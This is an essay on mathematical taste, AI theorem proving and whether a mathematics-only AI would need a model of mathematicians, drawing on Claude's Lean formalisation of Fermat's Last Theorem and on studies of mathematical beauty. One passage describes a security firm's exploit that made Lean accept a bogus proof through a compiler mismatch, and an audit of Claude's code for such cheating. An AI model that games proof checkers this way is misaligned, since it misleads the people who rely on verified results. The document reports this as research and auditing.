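# Mathematical taste and problem selection: whether an AI can do mathematics on its own without modelling mathematicians

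## Why a correct proof does not show that the theorem was worth proving

Mathematical taste is the judgement mathematicians use to decide which conjectures to attack, which definitions to introduce, and which results to state or report. They learn it from teachers, colleagues and the literature, and seldom write it down as rules.

AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can read them. Software can check each step of a proof, but it can't check in the same way whether the theorem was worth proving. An AI system that chose its own mathematical problems would therefore need some substitute for taste, and an obvious candidate is a model of the people who have it. This matters for AI safety because some researchers see promise in systems that know a great deal of mathematics and nothing about people.

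Mathematics starts from axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms by steps of logic, and a proof records those steps. A lemma is a theorem used mainly to prove another theorem. A conjecture is a statement that someone expects to be true but nobody has proved. A definition names a kind of object. For example, a whole number greater than 1 is called "prime" if only 1 and the number itself divide it. Unlike a claimed theorem, a definition can't turn out to be false, though it can be useless.

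### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether a proof is correct, that is, whether the result follows from a set of basic axioms by the rules of logic alone (*Living proof*, Plus Magazine). Lean is a widely used one. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and many contribute to Mathlib, a shared library of machine-checked mathematics.

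To see what checking a proof in Lean involves, take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. A human reader accepts this without working through the steps. A Lean proof has to give the k for the sum. If the two numbers are a + a and b + b, then k is a + b, and the proof must show that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b), using earlier theorems about reordering and regrouping sums. Lean checks each step against the axiom, definition or earlier theorem that justifies it, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

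The same procedure works for very long proofs. Around 1637 the French lawyer Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2, a claim now known as Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running the company's language model Claude took 11 days to write a version that Lean could check, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to August 2026 and records that the finished proof contains none of the placeholders that Lean users put in for missing steps. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched Mathlib's own version of Fermat's claim. That comparison matters because Lean verifies the proof of whatever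 formal statement it is given, and only people can judge whether that statement expresses what Fermat meant.

Checking has its own weak points. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got Lean to display a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. It used a function that cuts a slice out of a piece of text. For a one-byte slice at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole original. Evaluating the function both ways produced a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel, the small core of Lean that does the checking, was not at fault, and Lean's developers repaired the mismatch within days. Lean can also print the axioms on which a theorem depends,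 and for the bogus proof it listed the three standard ones plus an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only the standard three.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, looked for this sort of cheating in Anthropic's code. He had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the hundred or so it found, and concluded that they set up a harmless convenience. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that the result shows a great deal about what formalisation can now do. But he also said that the mathematics follows the early literature and "adds nothing". He had already put the odds that Wiles's proof was right at 99.9%, so the check could raise his confidence by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

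### True statements without end

A machine that can check proofs can also generate them without any insight. A proof in a formal language is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so a computer can write out every string in order of length, run the checker on each, and print the theorem whenever the checker accepts a proof. Every theorem provable from the axioms eventually appears. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described an exhaustive search of this kind in 1957 and called it the "British Museum algorithm". Gangloff (2026) writes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that it served as the first baseline of automated reasoning, and it yields almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics.

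A list of every provable statement includes 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and every other sum. For each theorem P it also includes "P and P", and "P or Q" for every statement Q. The list misses some true statements. Yuri Matijasevich showed in 1970 that no procedure can settle every Diophantine equation (an equation whose solutions have to be whole numbers or fractions), so some equations have no solution and no proof of that fact. Goldfeld (1996) calls the result dismal in *Beyond the Last Theorem*. This gap matters little here, since the provable statements alone never run out.

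One might hope to clean up the list by throwing away sums and logical padding. But plenty of dull theorems look respectable. Set Fermat's equation beside another of the same form:

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

7xⁿ + 22yⁿ = 116zⁿ

For n = 2, both equations have solutions in positive integers: 3, 4 and 5 for Fermat's, and 2, 2 and 1 for the other, since 28 + 88 = 116. Neither has any for n greater than 2. Wiles needed 129 pages to prove this for Fermat's equation, while the proof for the other takes a paragraph.

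Suppose the lower equation had a solution for some n greater than 2, and count how many times 2 divides each term. Raising a number to the nth power multiplies its count by n. Because 7 is odd, the count for 7xⁿ is a multiple of n. Because 22 is 2 × 11, the count for 22yⁿ is one more than a multiple of n, and because 116 is 4 × 29, the count for 116zⁿ is two more than a multiple of n. Since n is at least 3, these three counts all differ. When two numbers have different counts, their sum has the smaller one. So the left side has the same count as either 7xⁿ or 22yⁿ, which differs from the count of the right side, and no solution exists.

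The argument also works if we replace 7 with any odd number, 22 with twice any odd number, and 116 with four times any odd number. A short program could print a million theorems of Fermat's form, each with a proof that Lean would accept, but nobody would read them.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the interest in Fermat's theorem. With other coefficients the counting argument breaks down, and some of those equations may be very hard, but that doesn't make anyone care about them. Even Fermat's own claim had very little interest for Carl Friedrich Gauss as an isolated proposition because, as he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Fermat Theorem Quotes*, "a multitude of such theorems can easily be set up" that nobody could prove or disprove. However, he added that the problem had sent him back to some old ideas for a large extension of number theory.

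Goldfeld, a mathematician at Columbia University, reached a similar view after the proof. He called Fermat's theorem crisp, clean and "virtually useless", and thought its importance lay in the theorem from which it follows. Wiles, with his former student Richard Taylor, had proved most of a conjecture by Goro Shimura, Yutaka Taniyama and André Weil, and Kenneth Ribet had shown in the 1980s that Fermat's theorem would follow from it. The conjecture links elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, to modular functions, which belong to the study of rigid motions. The two fields had developed separately, and the link let number theorists use a century's worth of techniques from the study of modular functions.

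No such link exists for 7, 22 and 116. The coefficients are arbitrary, and a solution would help with nothing else. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino, Poesia and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people and language models judge problems, lists both faults among its reasons for finding a problem uninteresting, namely that the statement is contrived and that the result seems irrelevant to other interesting areas of mathematics. It also lists reasons that depend on the reader, such as having seen very similar problems before or finding the result expected. A program might detect a link between two areas by looking at the mathematics, but it needs some information about readers to know what will surprise them.

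Rejecting theorems about equations with arbitrary-looking coefficients would exclude some that are worth proving. The equation 3x³ + 4y³ + 5z³ = 0 has non-zero solutions in real numbers and in remainders after division by any whole number greater than 1, but its only whole-number solution is x = y = z = 0. It is famous among number theorists because it shows that solutions of the first two kinds do not guarantee a non-zero whole-number solution.

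### The choices that checking leaves open

Someone has to pick the problem. In 1900 David Hilbert presented twenty-three unsolved problems to a congress in Paris because, as Goldfeld recounts, he believed they should guide the future of mathematics. Fermat found his problem while reading the Greek mathematician Diophantus, who had found three fourth powers that add up to a square (12⁴ + 15⁴ + 20⁴ = 481²). Fermat asked in the margin of his copy why Diophantus had not looked for two. In the Anthropic run nobody chose a problem in this sense, because the target was already more than 350 years old.

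Checking helps even less with definitions. Lean accepts any well-formed definition, and "a number whose decimal digits add up to 37" is as well formed as "prime number". Yet a good definition can determine what later mathematicians are able to prove. Without the concept of a modular function, Shimura, Taniyama and Weil could not have stated their conjecture.

Claude's agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, so about 800 correct theorems were not needed. Lean could not identify these as they came in. The agents chose what to attempt next from a shared graph of theorem statements on a platform called Prove2Me, and the overall route came from a published exposition of Wiles's argument. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, occasionally added his own priorities, such as finishing a theorem of Mazur's soon.

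Finally, someone decides which results to show other people, and Gangloff says this selection becomes the bottleneck as results become easier to generate. The agents can write faster than Mathlib's maintainers can read. The library has around 3,000 proposed additions open, and its maintainers, Buzzard among them, don't accept reviews by AI, so none of Anthropic's 13 million lines can currently enter it.

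A machine could in principle make each of these choices. A system that made all of them would be doing mathematics on its own in a sense that the Fermat run, though impressive, was not.

### Mathematics without a picture of people

Once someone has written down a statement, a computer can check any attempted proof of it without relying on anyone's opinion. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) therefore gives theorem proving as an example of a task that is complex, well specified and independent of humans. The safety idea is that a mathematics-only AI system, one that knew and worked on nothing but mathematics, might become very capable without having a model of people that it could use against them.

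It would lack a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant use the term for models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour and approval, or from the processes in the world that produce those expressions. They also apply it to systems that model or imitate other aspects of human thinking and behaviour. They urge more work on systems without human models, chiefly because a system that can predict our approval may learn to win it without deserving it.

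One of their examples is an accurate machine-learned model of whether people would approve of described outcomes. If the outcomes are replaced with theorems, the model predicts mathematical taste. This is a problem for the safety idea, because proving a given statement is independent of humans but choosing the statement may not be. A system that does both has a well-specified goal only for the proving. Kumar and Garrabrant recognize the general difficulty. They write that avoiding human models requires someone to first turn useful tasks into well-specified ones, and that this must be done by either a human or a system that does not itself model humans.

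They also concede that the separation is never perfect. Under the heading "Implicit Human Models" they note that even seemingly independent tasks leak some information about the human motives behind them, and that highly abstract puzzles still carry information about their designers, especially if the designer tuned them to encode problems closer to human concerns. The leak from a single problem is tiny, however. Three coefficients drawn at random between 1 and 1,000 would all be 1 once in a billion draws, so a system assigned Fermat's equation has strong evidence that the sender did not draw at random and likes simple statements. It has learned nothing about whether the sender is gullible, is tired, or controls the power supply.

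Kumar and Garrabrant do not distinguish degrees of human content. The three degrees below are this reference's own, and they address how much human content is too much.

1. *Problems handed over by people.* The system receives conjectures, and perhaps a library of definitions, and tries to prove things. Human taste has shaped the input, but nothing in the system needs to represent the people who supplied it.
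2. *A statistical profile of past choices.* The system holds a score fitted to what mathematicians have singled out before. Gangloff's version, fitted to selections recorded in Mathlib, is a set of weights on fifteen measurable features, among them the length of a theorem's proof relative to its statement.
3. *A model that predicts mathematicians as agents.* The system represents what mathematicians know, want and expect, and can work out how they would react to something new, including things that are not theorems.

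Whether a system models mathematicians depends on what it ends up containing, whatever its builders intended. A capable learner given enough hand-picked problems could infer a profile of the people who picked them without being asked to.

Whether an AI system that does mathematics on its own must model people depends on how it gets its problems. If people supply them, it needs no such model, but then it does only the proving on its own. If it chooses problems using a statistical profile, it does contain a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition, though it is hard to see how anyone could be manipulated with fifteen weights on the shape of a proof. The doubt is whether so thin a profile can choose well, particularly among new definitions and in areas where nobody has chosen anything yet. If the system predicts mathematicians as agents, it has the kind of model the safety idea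 was meant to exclude, and we can no longer argue that it is safe because it is ignorant of people.

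## What mathematicians go by when they choose problems and definitions

A machine that chose its own mathematics would need some replacement for what guides mathematicians now. Many mathematicians have tried to describe that guidance. Some judge a theorem or definition by its connections to the rest of mathematics, and others by what it does for the people who study it. The difference matters because a machine could in principle trace the connections without knowing anything about people.

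### Hardy, Poincaré and von Neumann on taste

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that he wanted theorems to be serious, meaning that they connect significant ideas. He considered an idea significant if it links naturally with many others. As an example of a theorem that isn't serious, he noted that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089), apart from numbers that read the same in both directions. This is mildly surprising, but it doesn't lead to further mathematics. Part of the reason is clear without asking a mathematician. Reversing a number's digits depends on writing it in base ten, whereas a prime number is prime in any base.

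Hardy named generality and depth as marks of significance. A general idea turns up in many different places, though he warned that a statement can be so general that it becomes insipid. A theorem is deeper when its proof needs more advanced ideas. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses only divisibility, while proving how their density falls among large numbers takes much more advanced methods. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) lists Hardy's criteria for beautiful proofs as economy, significance, depth, generality, unexpectedness and inevitability. A program could estimate several of these from the mathematics alone, but not unexpectedness, which depends on the reader.

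In a 1908 essay on how good ideas come to mathematicians, Henri Poincaré described the unconscious mind forming great numbers of combinations of ideas, nearly all of them useless. A sense of beauty then lets only the harmonious ones through to consciousness. (The British Museum algorithm generates combinations without this filter.) He thought beautiful combinations tended to be the useful ones, because a mind can take in a harmonious arrangement as a whole, and seeing it whole helps to suggest a general law. So on his account, the limit on how much a human mind can grasp at once helps mathematicians find structure.

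Poincaré called this sense a "real aesthetic feeling that all true mathematicians recognize" (quoted in Inglis and Aberdein, *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, 2014). He gave no way of identifying true mathematicians that doesn't depend on this feeling.

John von Neumann was less confident that taste would keep a subject healthy. In his 1947 essay "The Mathematician", he argued that mathematical ideas originate in experience but then develop from almost entirely aesthetic motives. The further a subject moves from its empirical source, he warned, the greater the danger that it follows the line of least resistance and becomes "a disorganized mass of details and complexities". He thought related subjects with closer empirical connections could prevent this, as could the influence of people with exceptionally good taste. The blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* by Peter Woit, a mathematical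 physicist at Columbia, quotes the essay at length.

Von Neumann's warning applies with some force to a mathematics-only system, since its builders would deliberately cut it off from everything empirical. It would keep whatever traces of physics and commerce survive in the mathematics it started from, but would get nothing new from either. If von Neumann was right, such a system would depend on its taste even more than mathematicians do.

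"The Two Cultures of Mathematics" (2000), by the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, distinguishes two tastes in mathematics. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand theories better, and others learn theory in order to solve problems. Gowers defends the second group, many of whom work in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. Combinatorics can look like a collection of unrelated puzzles because it is held together less by big theorems than by general methods, such as the rule of thumb that a randomly chosen arrangement often does nearly as well as the best one. A program that judged importance by counting which theorems use which others would undervalue such a field, because the count would leave out its rules of thumb.

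### When a definition turns out to be natural

Taste in definitions is harder to describe than taste in theorems, because a definition has no proof to examine. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden, who writes about what makes a mathematical concept natural or fruitful, has used the Legendre symbol as a test case. It is a good test case because its definition looks contrived.

For an odd prime p and a whole number a, the symbol (a/p), which is not a fraction, equals 0 if p divides a. Otherwise it equals 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as a on division by p, and −1 if none does. For p = 7, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So (1/7), (2/7) and (4/7) are 1, while (3/7), (5/7) and (6/7) are −1.

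The Legendre symbol is multiplicative, meaning that (ab/p) = (a/p)(b/p) for all a and b, though its three cases look arbitrary on first reading. For p = 7, the symbols of 3 and 5 are both −1, and their product 15 leaves remainder 1, whose symbol is 1, as required. Lean would just as readily accept a function that assigns 1 to the remainders 1, 2 and 3 and −1 to the remainders 4, 5 and 6, but that function is not multiplicative, because 2 × 2 = 4 while 1 × 1 is not −1. A single formula also covers all three cases of the Legendre symbol, since (a/p) always leaves the same remainder on division by p as a raised to the power (p − 1)/2. With p = 7 the power is 3, so 2³ = 8 leaves 1, while 3³ = 27 leaves 6, the same remainder as −1.

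The strongest evidence comes from comparing two primes. If p and q are different odd primes, then

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

A number is a square modulo a prime if it leaves the same remainder as some square on division by that prime. Leonhard Euler conjectured and Gauss first proved that, for different odd primes p and q, p is a square modulo q exactly when q is a square modulo p, unless both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case exactly one of the two holds. This is the law of quadratic reciprocity. To find out whether 7 is a square modulo 29, we could try squares one after another, or we could use the law. Since 29 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, 7 is a square modulo 29 exactly when 29 is a square modulo 7. It is, because 29 leaves remainder 1 on division by 7, and 1 is a square. We can check this directly, since 6² = 36 = 29 + 7. The definition deals with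 one prime at a time, and nothing in it suggests that the two questions should be related.

Later mathematicians found similar laws for cubes and fourth powers, and in 1927 Emil Artin proved a general law that includes quadratic reciprocity as a special case. The Legendre symbol now looks like the simplest member of a large family. Tappenden's example suggests that mathematicians learn whether a definition is natural by seeing what it allows them to prove, rather than by how it feels when they first meet it.

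That supports the structural explanation. Every fact in the last few paragraphs concerns remainders, and a machine could establish all of them without any information about Legendre, Gauss or their readers. But although the reciprocity law had already been stated when Legendre introduced his notation in 1798, Artin's law was more than a century away. Someone deciding today which of a thousand new definitions to develop must likewise choose before the theorems that would justify the choice exist.

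Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, meets the same difficulty in an essay discussed by Inglis and Aberdein. He gives an incomplete list of twenty-one qualities that good mathematics can have, and observes that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. New work has not had time to lead to anything, so there he relies on experience, which gives a mathematician an "undefinable sense" that a result belongs to a larger puzzle. Inglis and Aberdein object that students with almost no such experience still seem able to appreciate some arguments aesthetically. Perhaps they do, but it is much easier to like a finished argument than to guess where an unfinished one will lead.

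### Whether a good prover must already have taste

Gowers later argued that machines could learn to choose. His lecture at a 2022 symposium in Toronto answered an essay by the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh, who had imagined a program that teaches itself university mathematics overnight and is then released to the world. Much of the essay is about what makes a statement interesting and how automation might change that. In the abstract, on the Fields Institute's *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?* page, Gowers claims that how interesting a statement is depends on objective features of how it fits into existing mathematical knowledge. He also claims that proving things and knowing what is worth proving are so closely linked that a program unable to tell interesting statements from boring ones would be very limited in what it could prove.

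The reasoning behind the second claim is presumably that a hard proof needs intermediate results, and a prover could state endlessly many at every stage. A prover that can't tell a promising lemma from a useless one like "P and P" will never get far. If so, any system that proves hard theorems has already acquired some taste from mathematics alone.

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't settle this, because the agents followed a route that people had already laid out. *The fall of the theorem economy*, by the former research mathematician David Bessis, offers some evidence against a strong version of the claim. It quotes Daniel Litt's review of First Proof, a set of ten research questions that a group of mathematicians released in February 2026. By Litt's count, the AI attempts together had probably solved between six and eight. But he found that human authors often invented useful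 objects and terminology along the way, whereas the models usually carried on without doing so. Provers have become much stronger since then, so we can't infer from this what they will do, but it does show that a system can solve some research problems without picking out the notions that would make the next problem easier.

The argument also has a gap, because taste in lemmas depends on having a target. A prover can learn which statements help with Fermat's Last Theorem by seeing which ones it ends up using, but it has no comparable way to learn that Fermat's Last Theorem, or the link between elliptic curves and modular functions, was worth the effort. One could reply that a theorem that is a target now often becomes a lemma later, and that a system working long enough on enough problems would see this. That seems plausible to us, but the system would need to start with problems that are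 themselves worthwhile.

### Understanding as the product

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the American geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, describes a popular model of mathematics. In this model, mathematicians start from definitions, write down questions about them, and look for proofs. Thurston objects that the model doesn't explain where the questions come from. He proposes instead to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and he measures their success by whether people can think more clearly and effectively as a result.

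Thurston observed that people new to computers often print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't want the printout. He saw the controversy over the four-colour theorem in the same way. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had shown by a massive computation that four colours are enough for any flat map. Thurston thought that few people seriously doubted the result, but that people still wanted a proof they could understand.

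His own early career was a harder case. When Thurston was a graduate student, several groups of mathematicians were focused on foliations, which divide a space into layers, roughly as pages divide a book. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems, including an exact condition for when a manifold (a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point) can have a foliation. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised each other not to enter it because Thurston was cleaning it out, and graduate students stopped working on it.

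Thurston denied that the subject was exhausted, since interesting and probably approachable questions remained. He blamed two other causes. He had written his papers in a formidable style that relied on background most readers didn't have, which made it hard for newcomers to enter the field. He had also supposed that people wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand things for themselves and to earn credit for their own theorems.

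Later mathematics supports him on the first point. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), the 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field had called for further work, especially by the more geometrical methods of his predecessors. Gaël Meigniez has since returned to Thurston's ideas and proved an unexpected result: every closed connected manifold of dimension four or more with Euler characteristic zero has a foliation in which every layer passes arbitrarily close to every point. Novikov's 1965 theorem guarantees that every foliation of certain three-dimensional spaces has a layer that closes up on itself. Such a layer can't come close to every point, so Meigniez's foliations show that Novikov's theorem does not extend to higher dimensions.

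Three machines choosing problems in 1976 could each make a different choice that we would call tasteful in some sense. One that predicts what mathematicians will work on next stops working on foliations when everyone else does. One that looks only for unsolved questions with rich connections keeps working on them. One that tries to increase what people understand probably stops proving theorems for a while and writes an introduction to the subject, which requires a fairly good idea of what its readers don't know.

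The popularity of a problem isn't a reliable guide to its value. Thurston observed that mathematicians follow fads because most of them don't like to be lonely, and that they would probably prove more theorems if they spread out more evenly. A system fitted to their past choices would learn the fads too. Thurston's geometrization conjecture, which says that every three-dimensional manifold breaks into pieces with one of a few standard geometries, went against thirty years of trends in topology, and topologists needed time to see what it meant and why it was relevant. A model of what they found interesting in 1975 would presumably have given the conjecture a low score. Grigori Perelman proved it two decades after Thurston proposed it, which also settled the century-old Poincaré conjecture.

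Bessis uses his own work to argue for the importance of understanding. He considers the second-best theorem of his career shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. He thinks the real innovation in that paper was two definitions. One of them later became the key ingredient in his solution of a classical conjecture, and solving that conjecture made his reputation. In his view, solving a well-known problem used to be evidence that someone had come up with a new concept, but it no longer is, because AI supplies solutions without the concepts.

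He quotes Peter Scholze, also a Fields medallist, who cares most about definitions but thinks nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. Scholze thinks mathematicians have to detect the problems where progress will require a new concept. The Legendre symbol fits this view, since it came out of work on a particular question about primes. Scholze's view also means that choosing definitions and choosing problems can't easily be handed to separate parts of a machine.

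In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are its residue. He thinks the scarce part of the work is deciding which definitions are worth making and which objects deserve names, and he wrote in August 2026 that no AI system yet did this. He concedes that he knows of nothing that would prevent a machine from eventually doing it. But someone would still have to recognise the good choices, and he doubts that a ranking trained on existing judgements could, because the value of a notion lies in what people can later build on it.

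That objection is serious, but it applies to humans too. Nobody in 1798 could foresee Artin's law either. If experienced mathematicians guess well without knowing the future, they must be using signs available at the time, and a machine might use them too. Collas also stipulates at the start that "understanding" will mean human understanding, and leaves open whether machines could have their own. Under that definition, the claim that mathematics is for understanding already implies that it is for people.

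### How far mathematicians agree

In *As Thurston says?*, Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor criticise the habit of drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations of famous mathematicians, whose opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable. A small group of researchers has instead asked large numbers of ordinary mathematicians to make judgements under controlled conditions.

Matthew Inglis, a mathematics education researcher at Loughborough University, and Andrew Aberdein, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, studied the words mathematicians use to describe proofs. They asked 255 mathematicians, 146 of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how accurately each of eighty adjectives described it. They found five groups of adjectives whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. They named four of the groups aesthetics, intricacy,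 utility and precision, and the fifth consisted of words like "careless" that hardly anyone applied to their chosen proof. Together, the five groups accounted for 44.7% of the variation in the ratings.

The results count against the traditional view that beauty is simplicity. The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. (A correlation of 1 means that two ratings move in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) "Beautiful" and "enlightening" had a correlation of 0.57, which gives some support to Gian-Carlo Rota, a mathematician who thought his colleagues said "beautiful" when they meant "enlightening". But this is far from showing that the two words mean the same thing, and "ingenious" and "striking" correlated slightly better with "beautiful". Inglis (2026) points out in *When a proof feels beautiful* that a sense of beauty does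 not seem to need complete understanding.

The first study couldn't measure agreement, because everyone had a different proof in mind. For the next one, Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, gave 112 mathematicians the same proof. The theorem says that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. In the proof, P and L are the closest point and line among all pairs where L passes through at least two of the points and P is one of the points not on L. If L contained three of the points, two of them would lie on the same side of the spot on L nearest to P (or one would lie on the spot itself). The nearer of those two would then be closer to the line through P and the farther one than P is to L, which contradicts the choice of P and L. So L contains exactly two of the points.

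The proof comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of exceptionally beautiful proofs whose editors call this one "simply the best". Of the 112 mathematicians, 51 gave it comparatively high marks for aesthetics, precision and usefulness, 25 thought it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and 36 gave it low marks on everything. Sa and colleagues report that about 60% rated it below the midpoint of the aesthetic scale.

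In a follow-up with 203 mathematicians, half were told where the proof came from. Pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof more highly than those who didn't, but applied mathematicians did not. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, take this as evidence that mathematicians adjust their judgements of beauty to match other people's. At least some of what looks like shared taste is therefore deference, which a machine would have no mathematical reason to copy.

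Sa and colleagues suspected that the method obscured agreement, because two people may rank proofs identically while one gives higher marks. So they asked only for comparisons. Each participant saw twenty random pairs from a set of twenty equations, with short descriptions, and clicked on the more beautiful equation in each pair. The participants were 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates studying mathematics.

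The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn clicks into scores. It gives each equation i a number βᵢ, sets the probability that people choose i over j at 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)), and finds the numbers that best fit the choices people made. British mathematicians' choices gave Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, a score of 2.39, and the second Bianchi identity, a formula from the geometry of curved spaces, a score of −1.46. On those scores, they would choose Euler's identity over the Bianchi identity about 98% of the time, but Pythagoras's theorem (0.76) over Fermat's Last Theorem (0.60) only about 54% of the time.

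| Rank out of 20 | British mathematicians | Chinese mathematicians | British undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's identity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythagoras's theorem | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The derivative of eˣ is eˣ | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| Gauss–Bonnet theorem | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Second Bianchi identity | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The British and Chinese mathematicians' scores had a correlation of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.94. When the researchers repeatedly split either country's group into two halves of twelve, the halves correlated at 0.72. After a standard correction for group size, two groups of 24 from the same country would be expected to correlate at about 0.84. So mathematicians from different countries agreed about as well as mathematicians from the same country would be expected to, though the estimate is rough because there were only twenty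 equations. The British undergraduates' scores correlated at 0.78 with those of the British mathematicians. In a second study, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs, and their agreement, measured by the same splitting method, was 0.64.

Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare how well several proofs of one proposition explained it, and found extremely high agreement among their judgements.

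These figures are group averages, which can be stable even when individuals differ a good deal. Participants in the earlier study also differed in more than how harshly they marked, since one group found the proof useful but imprecise and another found it neither useful nor imprecise. A system trained on pooled judgements could reproduce the average quite well without resembling any particular mathematician.

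A larger problem is that participants in these studies compared finished and mostly famous objects, rather than choosing which open question to spend three years on or which of two new definitions to develop. Sa and colleagues didn't measure how well people knew the equations, and they acknowledge that familiarity may explain some of the agreement. Many participants had probably heard Euler's identity called beautiful, for example.

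In her doctoral thesis, Sa concluded that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what beauty consists of. Simplicity is an example, since mathematicians' use of the word "simple" was unrelated to their use of "beautiful", yet shorter equations scored higher in the comparisons. Among British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered the score by about 0.9 points. This suggests that collecting mathematicians' decisions will work better than asking for their rules when building a system to make mathematical choices.

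### Structure or people

If the worth of a problem or definition lies in mathematical structure, a mind that knew nothing about people could find it. But if it lies in helping people understand, the chooser has to know such things as what people have already learned, what they find hard and how much they can hold in mind. Agreement among mathematicians doesn't show which is true, because they would agree if they all perceived the same structure or if they had the same sort of brain and had read the same books.

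Independent discovery can be weaker evidence for structure than it looks, because the discoverers may have been working on the same inherited problem. Around 1830 János Bolyai in Hungary and Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia each published a geometry in which Euclid's axiom about parallel lines fails. Both had studied Euclid, and mathematicians had been worrying about that axiom for two thousand years, so it isn't very surprising that they found the same answer.

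Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jakob Bernoulli in Basel both described the fractions now called the Bernoulli numbers, which appear in the formulas for the sums 1ᵏ + 2ᵏ + … + nᵏ. Seki's account was published in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713, both posthumously. Shared culture is a poor explanation for why both men arrived at these numbers. Japan had very little contact with European scholars at the time, and Seki had learned from Chinese algebra, while Bernoulli had learned from a European tradition.

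Sa and colleagues make a similar argument for their own results. They grant that Chinese and Western mathematicians have influenced each other for centuries, but point out that Chinese mathematicians have repeatedly tried to preserve a distinctive style and that teaching in the two places differs. We think this answers the objection only partly. Whatever their style, mathematicians in both places learn Pythagoras, Euler and Fermat, and the twenty equations came from that shared material. The same largely applies to formal libraries that separate communities have built, since their authors draw on the same textbooks.

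Even Seki and Bernoulli had a lot in common, since both were human beings who counted things and wanted quick ways to add them up. Thurston lists the mental faculties that mathematicians rely on, including language, spatial sense and a feeling for processes in time, and notes that we think better about shapes we can imagine walking around in than about small ones. A mind without eyes or a body might care less about geometry. Historians also notice an independent discovery only when both people found something we still value, and we don't hear about the concepts that one tradition loved and no other needed.

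So rediscovery gives good reason to think that the early parts of mathematics, close to counting and measuring, would look similar to almost any mind. It gives much less reason to think this about the concepts professional mathematicians argue about now, which depend on long chains of earlier choices.

The quantum-computing pioneer Peter Shor suggested another kind of evidence in a comment on Woit's post. Occasionally an established theorem in one field turns out to be exactly the tool another field needs. Shor's gut feeling is that this happens because the people in the first field had good taste, and he can think of almost no other sure sign that a direction was worthwhile. If he is right, taste sometimes tracks connections that nobody has yet seen, which is hard to explain by fashion or the limits of human memory. A machine could look for the same sign, and could read far more mathematics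 than any person. But these connections appear late, and Shor adds that plenty of worthwhile research never produces one.

The case for modelling mathematicians is strongest where an audience is involved. Thurston recalled a workshop in 1980 at which he could explain parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts would have needed an hour. For other parts, the reverse was true. Because the theorem was the same for both groups, studying its structure would not show which part to explain slowly, or which lemma a particular community was missing. A system meant to increase human understanding needs that information.

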